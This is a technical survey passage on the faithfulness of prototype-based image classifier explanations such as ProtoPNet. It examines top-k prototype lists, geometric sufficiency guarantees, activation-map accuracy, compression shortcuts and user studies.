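Other researchers have the fuller display in mind. In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) consider ProtoPNet's explanations faithful because a person can audit each step as "a visible comparison followed by a simple product and sum". Nauta describes the explanation as all the prototypes with their weighted scores, or 2,000 entries for a bird. Such an explanation always guarantees the class because it leaves no activation free to vary, but Nauta objects that it can overwhelm the user.

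The printed table lies between the two. In the woodpecker example, the two totals guarantee that the red-bellied woodpecker outscores the red-cockaded woodpecker on any image with those totals, but they do not rule out the other 198 species. Printing all 200 totals would complete the guarantee. Saying that royal penguin scored 115 points and emperor penguin 47 would also guarantee the class, without mentioning any prototypes. Totals can do this because they already contain the result, so sufficiency alone is a poor test of a table.

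Soria and colleagues could answer that totals show which class won but not which comparisons made it win. Readers need the rows to learn that, and the published table leaves out most of them. An auditor can check the three multiplications printed for each woodpecker but cannot reproduce either total. "Misleading" still describes the list better than the table, because the table's totals let readers see how much is missing.

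### How a decision can survive without a guarantee

In the retention experiment of Davoodi and colleagues, ProtoPNet made most of the same decisions with only its top ten prototypes. This is compatible with guarantees that need hundreds, because a guarantee must hold even when the omitted prototypes take the activations least favorable to the predicted class. The experiment tested only the case where those activations are zero, assuming that is how Davoodi and colleagues removed the prototypes.

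In an invented example with the simplified weights, a bird image's top-10 list contains eight prototypes of the predicted class, with activations that add up to 24, and two prototypes of a rival class, with activations of 3 each. The lowest activation on the list is 2.5, so no prototype outside the list can exceed that. If all the prototypes outside the list are set to zero, the predicted class wins 24 to 6. But in the worst case, the rival's other eight prototypes each rise to 2.5 and add 20 points, so the rival wins 26 to 24.

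To exclude this rival, the algorithm has to bring the lowest listed activation below 2.25. Suppose the network has 300 prototypes of other species with activations between 2.25 and 2.5, no more than two from any one species. The algorithm must add all 300 and then at least one more, so the list has at least 311 prototypes. None of these 300 comes close to changing the decision for the actual image. The algorithm lists them only because it must include them all before the limit on the remaining prototypes can fall below 2.25.

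The retention test shows that the ten listed prototypes favour the predicted class on their own. The guarantee still fails because the list does not rule out other evidence that could outweigh them.

However, in ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, any list that guarantees the class also passes the retention test with zeros, so the share of sufficient lists cannot exceed the share that pass retention. ProtoPNet's retention rate is high, so this limit doesn't settle how many of its lists are sufficient. ProtoPool kept only 12 per cent of its decisions with ten prototypes, so at least 88 per cent of its top-10 lists were insufficient. This supports the "nearly all" claim more directly than any of the ProtoPNet averages, although it concerns a different design.

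ProtoPool's results are harder to reconcile for longer lists. Davoodi and colleagues found that ProtoPool kept 39 per cent of its decisions with 100 prototypes, so no more than 39 per cent of its top-100 lists could have guaranteed the class. In the 2026 experiment by Soria and colleagues, ProtoPool's sufficient lists averaged 67 ± 44 prototypes. By Cantelli's inequality, at least 37 per cent of them must have contained 100 or fewer. The two results are compatible only if the lengths have a very unusual distribution. More likely, the two trained networks behave differently or Davoodi and colleagues did not use zero as the replacement value. Running both tests on the same trained ProtoPool would show which explanation is right.

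## Guarantees built from distances between patches and prototypes

A top-k list gives every unlisted activation the same upper limit, the lowest activation on the list, and doesn't use the prototypes' positions relative to one another. Soria and colleagues therefore developed a second kind of explanation, which states the distances between particular latent patches and prototypes. Geometry limits the remaining distances, so each activation has a lowest and a highest possible value. The worst-case check applies to these values as before.

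### What the pairs have to cover

Each entry in such an explanation pairs one patch with one prototype and gives the distance or similarity between them. The first penguin image has four patches and five prototypes, so it has 20 pairs. In one of them, the fourth patch has a similarity of 8 to the royal beak.

A single patch-prototype pair can put a lower limit on a prototype's activation, because the network uses the best match among all patches. The royal beak's activation is therefore at least 8, whatever the other three patches contain. An upper limit depends on every patch. The emperor beak's activation is at most 1 only if none of the four patches matches it with a score above 1.

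If we use no geometry and let every unlisted similarity lie anywhere between 0 and 10, the shortest guarantee for royal penguin needs nine pairs, compared with two entries in the top-2 list. The nine pairs are one for the royal beak, four for the emperor beak and four for the emperor yellow neck patch. In the worst case, royal penguin wins by 130 points to 110.

Knowing a patch's distance to one prototype also limits how similar the patch can be to all the others. An explanation still needs at least one patch-prototype pair for each patch, because a patch with no known distance could match any prototype perfectly. A 7 by 7 grid therefore requires at least 49 pairs.

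### What one distance implies

The penguin example gives no distances between prototypes, so the geometry needs other numbers. For a patch z and prototypes p and q, the triangle inequality gives

|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

Suppose the patch is at distance 1 from prototype p, and prototype q is at distance 5 from p. The distance from the patch to q must then be between 4 and 6. In ProtoPNet's formula, with ε at 0.0001, the patch's similarity to p is 0.69 and its similarity to q is between 0.03 and 0.06. If we had only a top-1 list showing p at 0.69, the similarity to q could be anything up to 0.69.

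The range can be wider. Its width is twice the smaller of the two known distances, so a close match is much more informative than a distant one. If the patch and q are both 5 away from p, the patch could be anywhere from 0 to 10 away from q, and its similarity to q could be as high as the maximum of 9.21.

When an explanation lists several pairs for the same patch, one can use the tightest limits that any of them gives. A prototype's activation is then at most its highest upper limit, and at least its highest lower limit, across all patches.

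### Combining two distances

Suppose a patch is at distance 3 from prototype p and 4 from prototype q, and the prototypes are 5 apart. The patch then lies on two hyperspheres, one centred on each prototype. A hypersphere is the set of all points at a fixed distance from a centre, in any number of dimensions. The patch and the two prototypes form a right-angled triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. Its area is 6, so the patch is 2.4 from the line between p and q. The nearest point on that line is √(3² − 2.4²) = 1.8 from p.

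Soria and colleagues replace the two hyperspheres with a single one that has this point as its centre and a radius of 2.4. In general, if the radii are r1 and r2 and the centres are d apart, the new radius is

h = (2 / d) × √( s (s − d) (s − r1) (s − r2) ), where s = (d + r1 + r2) / 2

A further pair adds another hypersphere, which one can combine with the new one in the same way. The radius never grows.

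If a third prototype lies at distance 1 from the new centre, in a direction perpendicular to the line between p and q, the triangle inequality applied to p and q separately puts the patch between 0.94 and 5.06 from this prototype. The new hypersphere narrows the range to between 1.4 and 3.4, which lowers the highest possible similarity from 0.76 to 0.41.

For other prototypes, the triangle inequality gives tighter limits. If the third prototype lies on the line through p and q, at a distance of 5 from p on the side away from q, the two triangle bounds give a range of 6 to 8. The hypersphere gives 4.4 to 9.2 because it keeps only a centre and a radius, not the original distances. A program could calculate both and keep the tighter limits, but Soria and colleagues treat the two as separate methods.

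### An error in the printed formula

Soria and colleagues give the new centre as

p + √(r1² − h²) × (q − p) / d

A square root is never negative, so this formula always moves from p towards q. This is wrong when r2² is greater than r1² + d², because the centre then lies on the opposite side of p from q.

With radii of 13 and 15 and prototypes 4 apart, the new radius is 12 and the centre should be 5 behind p. The formula puts it 5 in front of p, 10 away from the correct position. The patch is about 15.6 from this centre, outside the hypersphere of radius 12 that should contain it. Limits calculated from this hypersphere can exclude the patch's true distance to a prototype, so a guarantee that relies on them could be false.

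The proof in their appendix establishes how far the new centre is from p but not in which direction. The correct signed offset is

(d² + r1² − r2²) / (2d)

This gives 1.8 in the first example and −5 in the second. Measuring from the centre of the larger hypersphere also avoids the problem. The mistake may be only in the written formula, since a program could use the correct sign.

### Adding pairs and then removing them

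The algorithm that builds these explanations works in two passes. The forward pass repeats three steps:

1. Add the closest pair of patch and prototype that is not yet in the explanation.
2. Recalculate the limits on all activations.
3. Check whether any rival class could still win, and stop if none can.

Choosing the closest pair each time can leave one patch with many pairs and another with none. Soria and colleagues therefore also use a version that spreads the pairs more evenly over the patches.

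The forward pass produces a sufficient explanation, but some pairs added early may no longer be needed. The backward pass tries removing each pair in turn and checks whether the explanation is still sufficient. If it isn't, the algorithm restores the pair and marks it as necessary. Neither pass needs a solver, and the running time grows roughly with the square of the explanation's length.

With triangle bounds, the result is also subset-minimal with respect to the check. Removing a pair can only loosen these bounds, so a pair that was necessary in a longer explanation is still necessary in a shorter one. Removing pairs in a different order might still give a smaller explanation.

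The same rule fails for hyperspheres, although Soria and colleagues state that it holds for every type of bound. In the example with the third prototype 5 beyond p, the distance to p alone places the patch between 2 and 8 from that prototype. Adding the distance to q changes the range to 4.4 to 9.2, which loosens the upper limit. A pair marked as necessary early in the backward pass could therefore become removable later, so one pass does not prove that the explanation is minimal. Keeping the tighter of the old and new limits after each step would prevent an added pair from loosening them.

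### Networks that do not use plain distances

In 2026, Soria and colleagues adapted these bounds to other networks. TesNet uses cosine similarity, which does not obey the triangle inequality even when one subtracts it from 1 to make a distance. The angles between vectors do obey it. If a patch has similarity a to p, and p has similarity b to q, then the patch's similarity to q lies between

a × b − √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²) and a × b + √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²)

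For similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, the range is 0 to 0.96. Converting the similarities to straight-line distances first would give a slightly wider range, −0.17 to 0.97. Soria and colleagues take the angle bound from Schubert's *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021), where it speeds up searches for similar items. They apply it only to patches and prototypes scaled to length 1.

They also replace hyperspheres with spherical caps, the regions of a sphere's surface within a given angle of a centre. If two prototypes are 90 degrees apart and a patch has a similarity of 0.6 to each, the patch lies about 53 degrees from both. The combined cap is centred midway between the prototypes and has a radius of about 32 degrees. The formula for this centre includes the sign missing from the 2025 version.

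The guarantee for PIP-Net does not need distances, because the prototype activations at each patch sum to 1. If two prototypes have activations of 0.7 and 0.2 at a patch and the explanation lists both, all the other prototypes together have only 0.1 there. An unlisted prototype's activation therefore cannot exceed the largest such remainder across all patches. Soria and colleagues call this the simplex bound, after the geometric term for a set of non-negative numbers with a fixed sum.

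The Gaussian variant of ProtoPNet divides each distance by the prototype's width, so multiplying by the width recovers the ordinary distance. If a patch is at a scaled distance of 2 from two prototypes with widths 1.5 and 2, its ordinary distances from them are 3 and 4. The hypersphere method can then use these distances to limit the patch's ordinary distance from a third prototype, and dividing those limits by the third prototype's width gives the limits on the scaled distance.

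ProtoPool computes a prototype's activation as its highest similarity to any patch minus its average similarity across patches. Soria and colleagues bound these two quantities separately, which gives valid bounds on the activation that are wider than necessary. Suppose an image has two patches, each with a similarity between 1 and 3. Their method allows an activation as high as 3 − 1 = 2, but the highest possible activation is 3 − 2 = 1, which occurs when the similarities are 3 and 1.

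### Comparing pairs with prototypes

The number of pairs in one explanation is not directly comparable to the number of prototypes in a top-k list. An entry in a top-k list gives a prototype's best match in the whole image, so it also limits that prototype's similarity at every other patch, whereas a pair describes only one patch. In 2025, Soria and colleagues adjusted for this by multiplying the length of each top-k list by the number of patches. For correctly classified birds, the average of 217 prototypes becomes 10,632 pairs, compared with 670.9 for the triangle method.

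That adjustment makes the geometric explanation look 16 times shorter, but a person reading the top-k list sees 217 entries, not 10,632. The relative sizes that Soria and colleagues reported in 2026 have the same limitation. Each is a fraction of the number of possible pairs, which grows with the grid, so a network with a finer grid can have a tiny relative size and still need hundreds of pairs.

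The two counts are equivalent only when the network has a single latent patch. The CIFAR networks of 2025 have this design, so the comparison is fairest for them.

### The results from 2025

The table gives the average number of pairs for each dataset. The averages come from five randomly chosen images per class, except for CIFAR-10. Soria and colleagues report no hypersphere results for the last four datasets. They say the method exceeded a two-day limit on some of the higher-resolution ones.

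| Dataset | Patches | Possible pairs | Triangle, correct | Triangle, incorrect | Hypersphere, correct | Hypersphere, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100 | 6.6 | 19.4 | 8.9 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 1,000 | 276.7 | 394.3 | 574.4 | 820.2 |
| MNIST | 16 | 1,600 | 6.2 | none sampled | 675 | none sampled |
| Oxford Flowers | 16 | 16,320 | 394.8 | 973.5 | – | – |
| Oxford Pets | 49 | 18,130 | 748.9 | 18,130 | – | – |
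| Stanford Cars | 49 | 96,040 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 | – | – |
| CUB-200 | 49 | 98,000 | 670.9 | 98,000 | – | – |

Soria and colleagues write that incorrect predictions for birds, pets and flowers require every possible pair. This matches their figures for birds and pets, but the 973.5 pairs for flowers are only 6 per cent of the possible pairs. That is close to the network's 1,020 prototypes, so they may have used a different unit for flowers, but the paper does not make this clear. The MNIST figure of 6.2 is also suspect because it is smaller than the number of patches, and each patch needs at least one pair.

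Even the bird and pet results cannot be subset-minimal. If a pair joins a prototype of the predicted class to a patch other than its best match, removing the pair from a complete list does not change the prototype's lowest possible activation, because the best match is still listed. The removal raises only the highest possible activation, which cannot make another class overtake the predicted class if the prototype has a larger weight for the predicted class. With ten such prototypes and 48 other patches for each, the backward pass should have removed at least 480 pairs.

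One possible reason is that the check failed for these images even with every pair listed, so every attempted removal failed too. Soria and colleagues mention that errors in standard software's distance calculations sometimes forced them to use looser bounds. Whatever the cause, the 98,000 figure does not show how much information is needed for a wrong prediction. It also accounts for most of the overall average for birds, 10,653 pairs, although only about a tenth of the sampled images can have been misclassified.

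### The results from 2026

The later experiments used newly trained networks and combined correct and incorrect predictions. The table gives the average number of pairs and, in brackets, the relative size.

| Network | Method | Oxford Flowers | Oxford Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Triangle | 5,273 (32.3%) | 7,869 (43.4%) |
| ProtoPNet | Hypersphere | 675 (4.1%) | 733 (4.0%) |
| TesNet | Angle | 10,438 (64.0%) | about 1,760 (9.7%) |
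| TesNet | Spherical cap | 187 (1.1%) | about 580 (3.2%) |
| Gaussian variant | Scaled triangle | 1,022 (6.3%) | 1,215 (6.7%) |
| Gaussian variant | Scaled hypersphere | 931 (5.7%) | 1,126 (6.2%) |
| PIP-Net | Simplex | 250 (0.2%) | 190 (0.1%) |

The TesNet figures for pets are conversions from the relative sizes, assuming the same grid and number of prototypes as ProtoPNet.

PIP-Net's relative sizes are the smallest partly because it has many more possible pairs. On pets, it needs about a quarter as many pairs as ProtoPNet with hyperspheres, but its relative size is about 40 times smaller. The percentage implies a grid of at least 165 positions, so 190 pairs are little more than one per position, and most patches must have nearly all of their total on a single prototype.

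The geometric methods are much slower than listing the top-k prototypes. For a pet image, Soria and colleagues computed ProtoPNet's top-k list in 0.1 seconds, an explanation with hyperspheres in 3 seconds and one with the triangle inequality in 106 seconds. The hypersphere method is faster here probably because it stops after far fewer pairs. In the Gaussian variant, where the two methods need similar numbers of pairs, hyperspheres took 142 seconds and the triangle inequality took 14. PIP-Net's simplex method took about a quarter of a second.

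Bird images were harder, and both geometric methods ran out of time on TesNet and the Gaussian variant. On ProtoPNet, the triangle method averaged 1,950 pairs and 214 seconds, while the hypersphere method averaged 1,349 pairs and 41 minutes. The hypersphere method's time had a standard deviation of over three hours, so a few images must have taken very long. On ProtoPool, both methods took less than eight seconds, and using hyperspheres reduced the average from 893 pairs to 272.

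The average of 1,950 is another reason to doubt the earlier result for errors. This ProtoPNet misclassified 16 per cent of birds. If each error had needed 98,000 pairs, the average would have exceeded 15,000, assuming the same grid and a representative sample of images.

### Long explanations or loose bounds?

In their 2025 paper, Soria and colleagues treat the length of explanations as a finding about the networks, but they also call it a "current limitation of our approach". Their results fit the second description better.

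The length of an explanation depends heavily on the method used, so it does not measure only what the network needs. For the same TesNet on flowers, the explanation needs 10,438 pairs with the angle method and 187 with spherical caps. For CIFAR-100, where pairs and prototypes are equivalent, the average is 897 with a top-k list, 673 with hyperspheres and 323 with the triangle inequality. The CIFAR-100 network therefore seemed to need nine tenths of its prototypes partly because the earlier explanation used only the ranking.

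The longest explanations also use more patch-prototype pairs than geometry requires. In a space with D dimensions, the distances from a patch to at most D + 1 suitably chosen prototypes determine its distances to all the others, much as distances to several satellites determine a position on Earth. ProtoPNet's vectors normally have between 128 and 512 components. With 49 patches, 6,321 pairs are therefore always enough for 128 components, and 25,137 for 512, to determine every activation and hence the class, whether or not the prediction is correct. The methods of Soria and colleagues can require more pairs because the triangle inequality uses one distance at a time and the hypersphere method discards information at each step.

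The length of an explanation also depends on the network. PIP-Net comes close to the minimum of one pair per position because its patches tend to match one prototype each. No one has shown that better bounds would make the explanations short enough to read. Even the shortest average for the Oxford datasets, 187 pairs, is far more than people would normally look at.

As with top-k lists, a failed check does not prove that the network's decision depends on a particular pair, because the worst case may be impossible. The lengths Soria and colleagues report are therefore upper limits on the length needed for a guarantee, if the calculated bounds are correct.

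## What a person can learn from the listed prototypes

A list of every prototype would show every activation, but it could still mislead. Readers see a piece of the new photograph beside a piece of a training photograph, but not the vectors, and they assume that the network matched the pieces because of the resemblance they can see.

For the first penguin image, a reader would see the fourth patch, the lower right quarter of the photograph, next to a picture of a royal penguin's beak. The activation of 8 shows that the network found a beak in that quarter only if the score came from there and a high score means that two regions look alike. The weighted sum guarantees neither condition. Adding the omitted prototypes does not correct these faults, because they are in what the list already shows, like ProtoTEx's use of a neighbouring text to stand for a prototype.

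### How the software marks a region

ProtoPNet's software marks a region by enlarging a prototype's 7 by 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the image, so that each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and smoothing the transitions between cells. It then draws a rectangle around the pixels with the highest values, usually the top 5 per cent. Five per cent of the image is about two and a half cells, but the rectangle can be much larger if the pixels are scattered. Davoodi and colleagues found rectangles that included part of the animal even though the map highlighted the background.

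Enlarging the map assumes that its lower right cell describes the lower right of the image. However, each layer of the encoder combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so after many layers a cell's receptive field, the area of the image it depends on, can be large or even cover the whole image. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) points out that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it.

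An encoder can also move information from one place to another. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a 3 by 3 pixel image and a two-layer encoder. Each layer copies the value one step up and to the left, and the second layer also shrinks the grid to 2 by 2. If only the top left pixel is bright, only the bottom right cell responds. The enlarged map then marks the bottom right of the image, which had no influence on the score.

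### How wrong the marked regions are in trained networks

The proof shows that the marked region can be wrong, but not how often. Xu-Darme and colleagues measured this with a deletion test. They removed up to 2 per cent of an image, starting with a map's highest-ranked pixels, and recorded how much of the original similarity score remained. They compared the enlarged map with two methods that trace the score back through the encoder. SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, averaged over noisy copies of the image. Prototype relevance propagation (PRP) divides the score among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

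On photographs of cars, ProtoPNet's similarity scores kept an average of 88 per cent of their value when Xu-Darme and colleagues removed the pixels selected by the enlarged map, and 68 per cent when they removed those selected by PRP. The difference was smaller on cropped photographs of birds, with 71 per cent for the enlarged map and about 61 per cent for PRP. A bird fills most of a cropped photograph, so even a poor map is likely to select pixels on the bird.

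They also counted the marked regions that seemed to show only background, meaning that less than 5 per cent of their pixels lay on the bird. They tested both ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. The table gives the percentages.

| Network and encoder | Prototypes, enlarged map | Prototypes, PRP | Test images, enlarged map | Test images, PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
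| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 35.4 | 0.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 15.4 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 16.6 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

With the enlarged maps, ProtoTree appears to base half of its matches on branches and sky, but almost all of this apparent bias disappears with PRP. ProtoPNet changes much less, partly because its photographs were cropped and ProtoTree's were not, so ProtoTree's figures don't apply to it. With VGG-19, a sixth of ProtoPNet's matches on test images still fall on the background under PRP, which suggests that the network does use the background in those cases.

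An imprecise map can make a sound decision look suspicious, but it can also make a bad one look sound. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work in which ProtoPNet's maps hid the network's reliance on a visual artefact, such as a watermark, that occurred with one class.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether pixels outside the rectangle can change the score. For each bird photograph, they took the most activated prototype and searched for the change outside its rectangle that would lower its activation the most. If the rectangle contained everything that affected the activation, no such change would lower it. In one of their illustrations, the activation fell by 75 per cent.

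The researchers also counted how many prototypes of other classes overtook the original one, and found that pixels outside all the displayed pictures can help decide which prototypes make the list. Of the four networks tested, ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on every measure except the movement of the rectangle, and TesNet was the least. Because the search looks for the most damaging change, it shows how far the score could depend on the rest of the image, but not how much of the original score came from there.

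### Correcting the map or the network

Wolf and colleagues judge ProtoPNet's maps by six axioms that an attribution, a division of a result among the input's features, should satisfy. They find that the maps violate three of them:

- Dummy: a pixel with no effect on the result gets no credit. The enlarged map can credit such pixels, as in the example with nine pixels.
- Completeness: the credits add up to the result being explained. The values of the enlarged map do not add up to the prototype's distance, which comes from a single cell.
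- Sensitivity: a pixel that changes the result gets some credit. Cutting the map off at the top 5 per cent removes credit from pixels that may have mattered.

They also object that the logarithm in ProtoPNet's similarity formula breaks a fourth axiom, linearity. This matters less for a list of prototypes, because the class score is an exact weighted sum of the activations, no matter how the network computes them.

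Their replacement, ProtoPFaith, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and satisfy all six axioms. Suppose we start with a blank image and restore its pixels one at a time in random order. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the prototype's distance when that pixel is restored. An exact calculation would require considering every subset of the pixels, so Wolf and colleagues use an approximation that passes means and variances through the network instead of single values.

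Both kinds of map were tested on the training images that supplied the prototypes. In these images the distance to the prototype is zero, and removing the pixels that matter should increase it. The table gives the average change, where a negative value means the distance increased.

| Dataset | ProtoPNet's map | ProtoPFaith |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | −0.0004 | −3.72 |
| Dogs (Stanford Dogs) | −0.0018 | −1.85 |
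| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | −0.0014 | −8.82 |

Removing the pixels highlighted by ProtoPNet's map had almost no effect, so its figures are close to zero. This is the main reason the advantage is more than a thousandfold. Wolf and colleagues ran this test only on the pictures of the prototypes, not on new images. The result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels, as it does in the tests that remove whole prototypes.

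The corrected maps are harder to read. They indicate that a prototype draws on most of the image, including much of the background, so no small crop can represent it. In the penguin example, the row for the royal beak might have to show most of the penguin. Wolf and colleagues accept this difficulty for the sake of faithfulness and leave open how to make such explanations understandable.

Sacha and colleagues instead change the network so that the small crop becomes more accurate. During training, they pass each image through the network a second time with everything outside the marked region hidden, and penalize any difference between the two similarity maps. They also cover random parts of the training images. These changes made the explanations more stable in all four networks, most of all in ProtoPNet, but the second pass lengthened training by about 40 per cent on average. Changing the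 network is the more promising remedy for a short list, because a better map cannot make a prototype local if it depends on the whole bird.

### When a close match does not look like one

A prototype can match an image region for a reason that nobody can see, even when the right region is marked. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this on ProtoPNet in two ways.

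First, they added noise too faint for a person to notice and tried to make a prototype match a different part of the bird, such as making a head prototype match the stomach. They used 200 correctly classified photographs and counted a success if, for any of the five most activated prototypes, the new place scored higher than the old one. They succeeded on 99.5 per cent of the photographs with a ResNet-18 encoder and 93 per cent with ResNet-34. Training the networks to resist such noise reduced these rates to 34 and 27 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent with ResNet-18 and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent with ResNet-34.

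Someone has to craft this noise on purpose, so the result says little about ordinary photographs. The second experiment is more realistic. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if a dataset combined two sources, and trained new networks on the mixture. They then tested these networks on photographs with and without the same compression:

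| Encoder | Accuracy with compression (%) | Accuracy without compression (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

The other 100 species had the same photographs in both tests, so the entire loss in accuracy comes from the compressed half. If the two halves have about the same number of photographs, accuracy on the compressed species fell by 63 to 72 percentage points. The networks had learned to recognize compression, but their explanations showed heads and wings.

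The tests in the earlier sections would not detect this fault. Suppose all the training photographs of royal penguins were compressed, and much of the royal beak's activation of 8 came from the compression. The beak would still be the largest contributor, and the top-2 list would still guarantee the class. But a reader would conclude that the network recognizes beaks, and would expect it to do equally well on uncompressed photographs.

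Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of the images during training, regardless of species. Accuracy without compression then rose to between 76 and 78 per cent, and the activations of the top prototypes became more stable. This remedy works only for a fault that the developers already suspect.

One general reason an image region can match a prototype it doesn't resemble is that training rewards a network for separating the classes. An image only needs to be closer to the right prototypes than to the wrong ones, even if it isn't close to any of them. Davoodi and colleagues trained a TesNet with only seven prototypes for seven kinds of cat and dog. It classified about 88 per cent of images correctly, although the matched regions looked little like the prototypes.

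One partial remedy is to state what a match depends on. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, alter an image's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture and measure how far the similarity falls at the same patch:

importance of a characteristic = similarity with the original image − similarity with the altered image

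In one case, a prototype from a spotted catbird matched a patch of a quite different colour. The scores showed that texture, contrast and shape mattered and hue did not, which makes sense for a spotted bird. A person who saw only the two pictures might have looked for something green. The method of Nauta and colleagues covers only the five characteristics they chose, which do not include compression. Their texture change smooths away fine detail, so it might expose the effect of compression indirectly.

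### Whether people accept the matches

Davoodi and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge prototypes and matches from images of birds, cars, cats and dogs. In one experiment, each question showed two matches, each pairing a prototype with the region it had matched. The workers chose the match whose regions were more similar, or answered "both" or "none". They accepted 42.98 per cent of TesNet's matches, the highest rate of any method, compared with 40.41 per cent for ProtoPNet and 31.71 per cent for ProtoPool.

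In a separate experiment, workers rated the prototypes themselves more favourably, finding 65.50 per cent of ProtoPNet's and 95.18 per cent of TesNet's acceptable. People can therefore understand a picture of a beak without seeing why the network matched it with a particular part of a new photograph.

The low rates for matches may slightly understate how many matches were good. A worker who saw one excellent match beside a fair one might have chosen only the first, even though "both" was an option. Davoodi and colleagues also took the regions from the networks' activation maps, so some of the rejected matches may have been good matches with the wrong region marked. Repeating the experiment with PRP maps would show how many were.

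More recent results suggest that whether people find a match convincing depends on how the network learned its prototypes. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) adapted the experiment to electrocardiograms, with seven final-year medical students as judges. The students found 82.9 per cent of matches convincing when the network had learned its prototypes from unlabelled recordings, and 67.9 per cent when it had learned them from diagnoses. The network that learned from diagnoses nonetheless classified better, with an average score of 0.900 against 0.881 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The study used only cases that both networks had classified correctly, so the students never saw an explanation of a mistake.

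Approval of an explanation can also vary with the predicted class. For *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis, a radiologist rated ProtoPNet's explanations of breast masses, each based on the two most activated prototypes. She found them satisfactory for 89 per cent of the masses that the network classified as malignant, but only 50 per cent of those it classified as benign. These ratings are one person's opinion, and like the students' judgements they measure whether an explanation is plausible, since a radiologist cannot tell from two prototypes whether another one determined the prediction.

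### Guessing the class from ten prototypes

Davoodi and colleagues also tested whether people could work out a network's decision from its top ten prototypes. For each image, participants saw the ten matches in order of activation. The first had a confidence of 100 per cent, and the others had percentages in proportion to their activations. Each prototype also carried the number of its class, which replaced the name so that knowledge of birds or cars would not help. Participants then guessed the number of the class the network had chosen. Across 607 explanations, they guessed correctly at these rates:

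| Network | Correct guesses (%) |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96.01 |
| TesNet | 92.86 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 89.92 |
| SPARROW | 85.40 |
| ProtoPool | 48.77 |

The result for ProtoPNet, which suggests that people can learn nearly everything about its decisions from ten prototypes, comes only from images that had passed Davoodi and colleagues' retention test with ten prototypes. They had good reason to select these images, because they wanted to know whether people can follow a list that represents the decision. But the selection also removed the images on which a careful reader would be most likely to go wrong.

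The penguin images illustrate this with two listed prototypes each. For the first image, a reader would see the royal beak at 100 per cent and the emperor yellow neck patch at 38 per cent, and would correctly guess royal penguin. For the second, the reader would see the same prototypes at 100 and 88 per cent and would probably guess royal penguin again, but the network classified the image as an emperor penguin. The second image fails the retention test with these two prototypes, so the experiment would have excluded it.

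The exclusions matter most for ProtoPool. With ten prototypes, they left only 12 per cent of its bird decisions. If people guessed 48.77 per cent of those correctly and got all the others wrong, they would be right about only 6 per cent of its bird decisions. The 48.77 per cent also reflects an incomplete display, because Davoodi and colleagues printed only the three main classes of each ProtoPool prototype.

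Participants can also guess the network's decision from the class numbers alone. If seven of the ten prototypes carry the number 52, a participant can answer 52 without looking at the pictures. This would explain how people could reject most of ProtoPNet's matches in one experiment and guess its decisions almost perfectly in another. A control group that saw the numbers and percentages without the pictures would show whether the pictures helped.

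The experiment shows that people can combine labelled evidence roughly as the network's last layer does. This matters because even a complete explanation would fail if readers could not combine the evidence in it. The experiment cannot show whether people notice when a list omits the evidence that determined the class.

### Whether readers notice missing evidence

No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people can tell when the list of prototypes is incomplete. The closest is probably *EPIC* (2025), which explains existing classifiers with prototypes. In one of its experiments, participants decided whether to agree with predictions that were sometimes wrong. In another, they saw explanations for the two most activated classes and had to say which class the network had chosen. But spotting a wrong prediction is different from spotting an incomplete list, because a list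 can show all the reasons for a wrong prediction or leave out reasons for a correct one.

Other studies test whether people can use the pictures. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 participants saw a prototype and chose which of four regions in a new image, if any, the model had matched with it. In *ProDG* (2026), participants chose between an explanation built from the most strongly activated classes and one built from random classes. Random classes are easier to reject than a close rival, and omitted evidence matters most when the rival is close. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had two groups of 25 people predict the behaviour of a simulated driver in familiar and unfamiliar situations, but it did not vary how much of the evidence they saw.

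The gap may persist because researchers assume that explanations are complete. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025), which proposes a benchmark for prototype explanations, does not test completeness or composition, on the grounds that they hold by design or do not differ between methods. The first reason is valid for the full set of prototypes and their weights, but not for the ten a user sees.

In some cases, such as the two penguin images with identical top-1 lists, no reader could detect the omission. Readers could only doubt that the list is enough to determine the network's decision. A study would therefore have to ask people which class they expect and how sure they are.

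Such a study could show participants pairs of top-10 lists that look equally convincing. In each pair, the network chose the class that the list favours in one case and a different class in the other. If participants were equally confident about both, they would be treating the list as all of the evidence. A second group could see the same lists with each class's total score printed underneath. For the second penguin image, the totals below the picture of the royal beak would be 137 points for emperor penguin and 115 for royal penguin.
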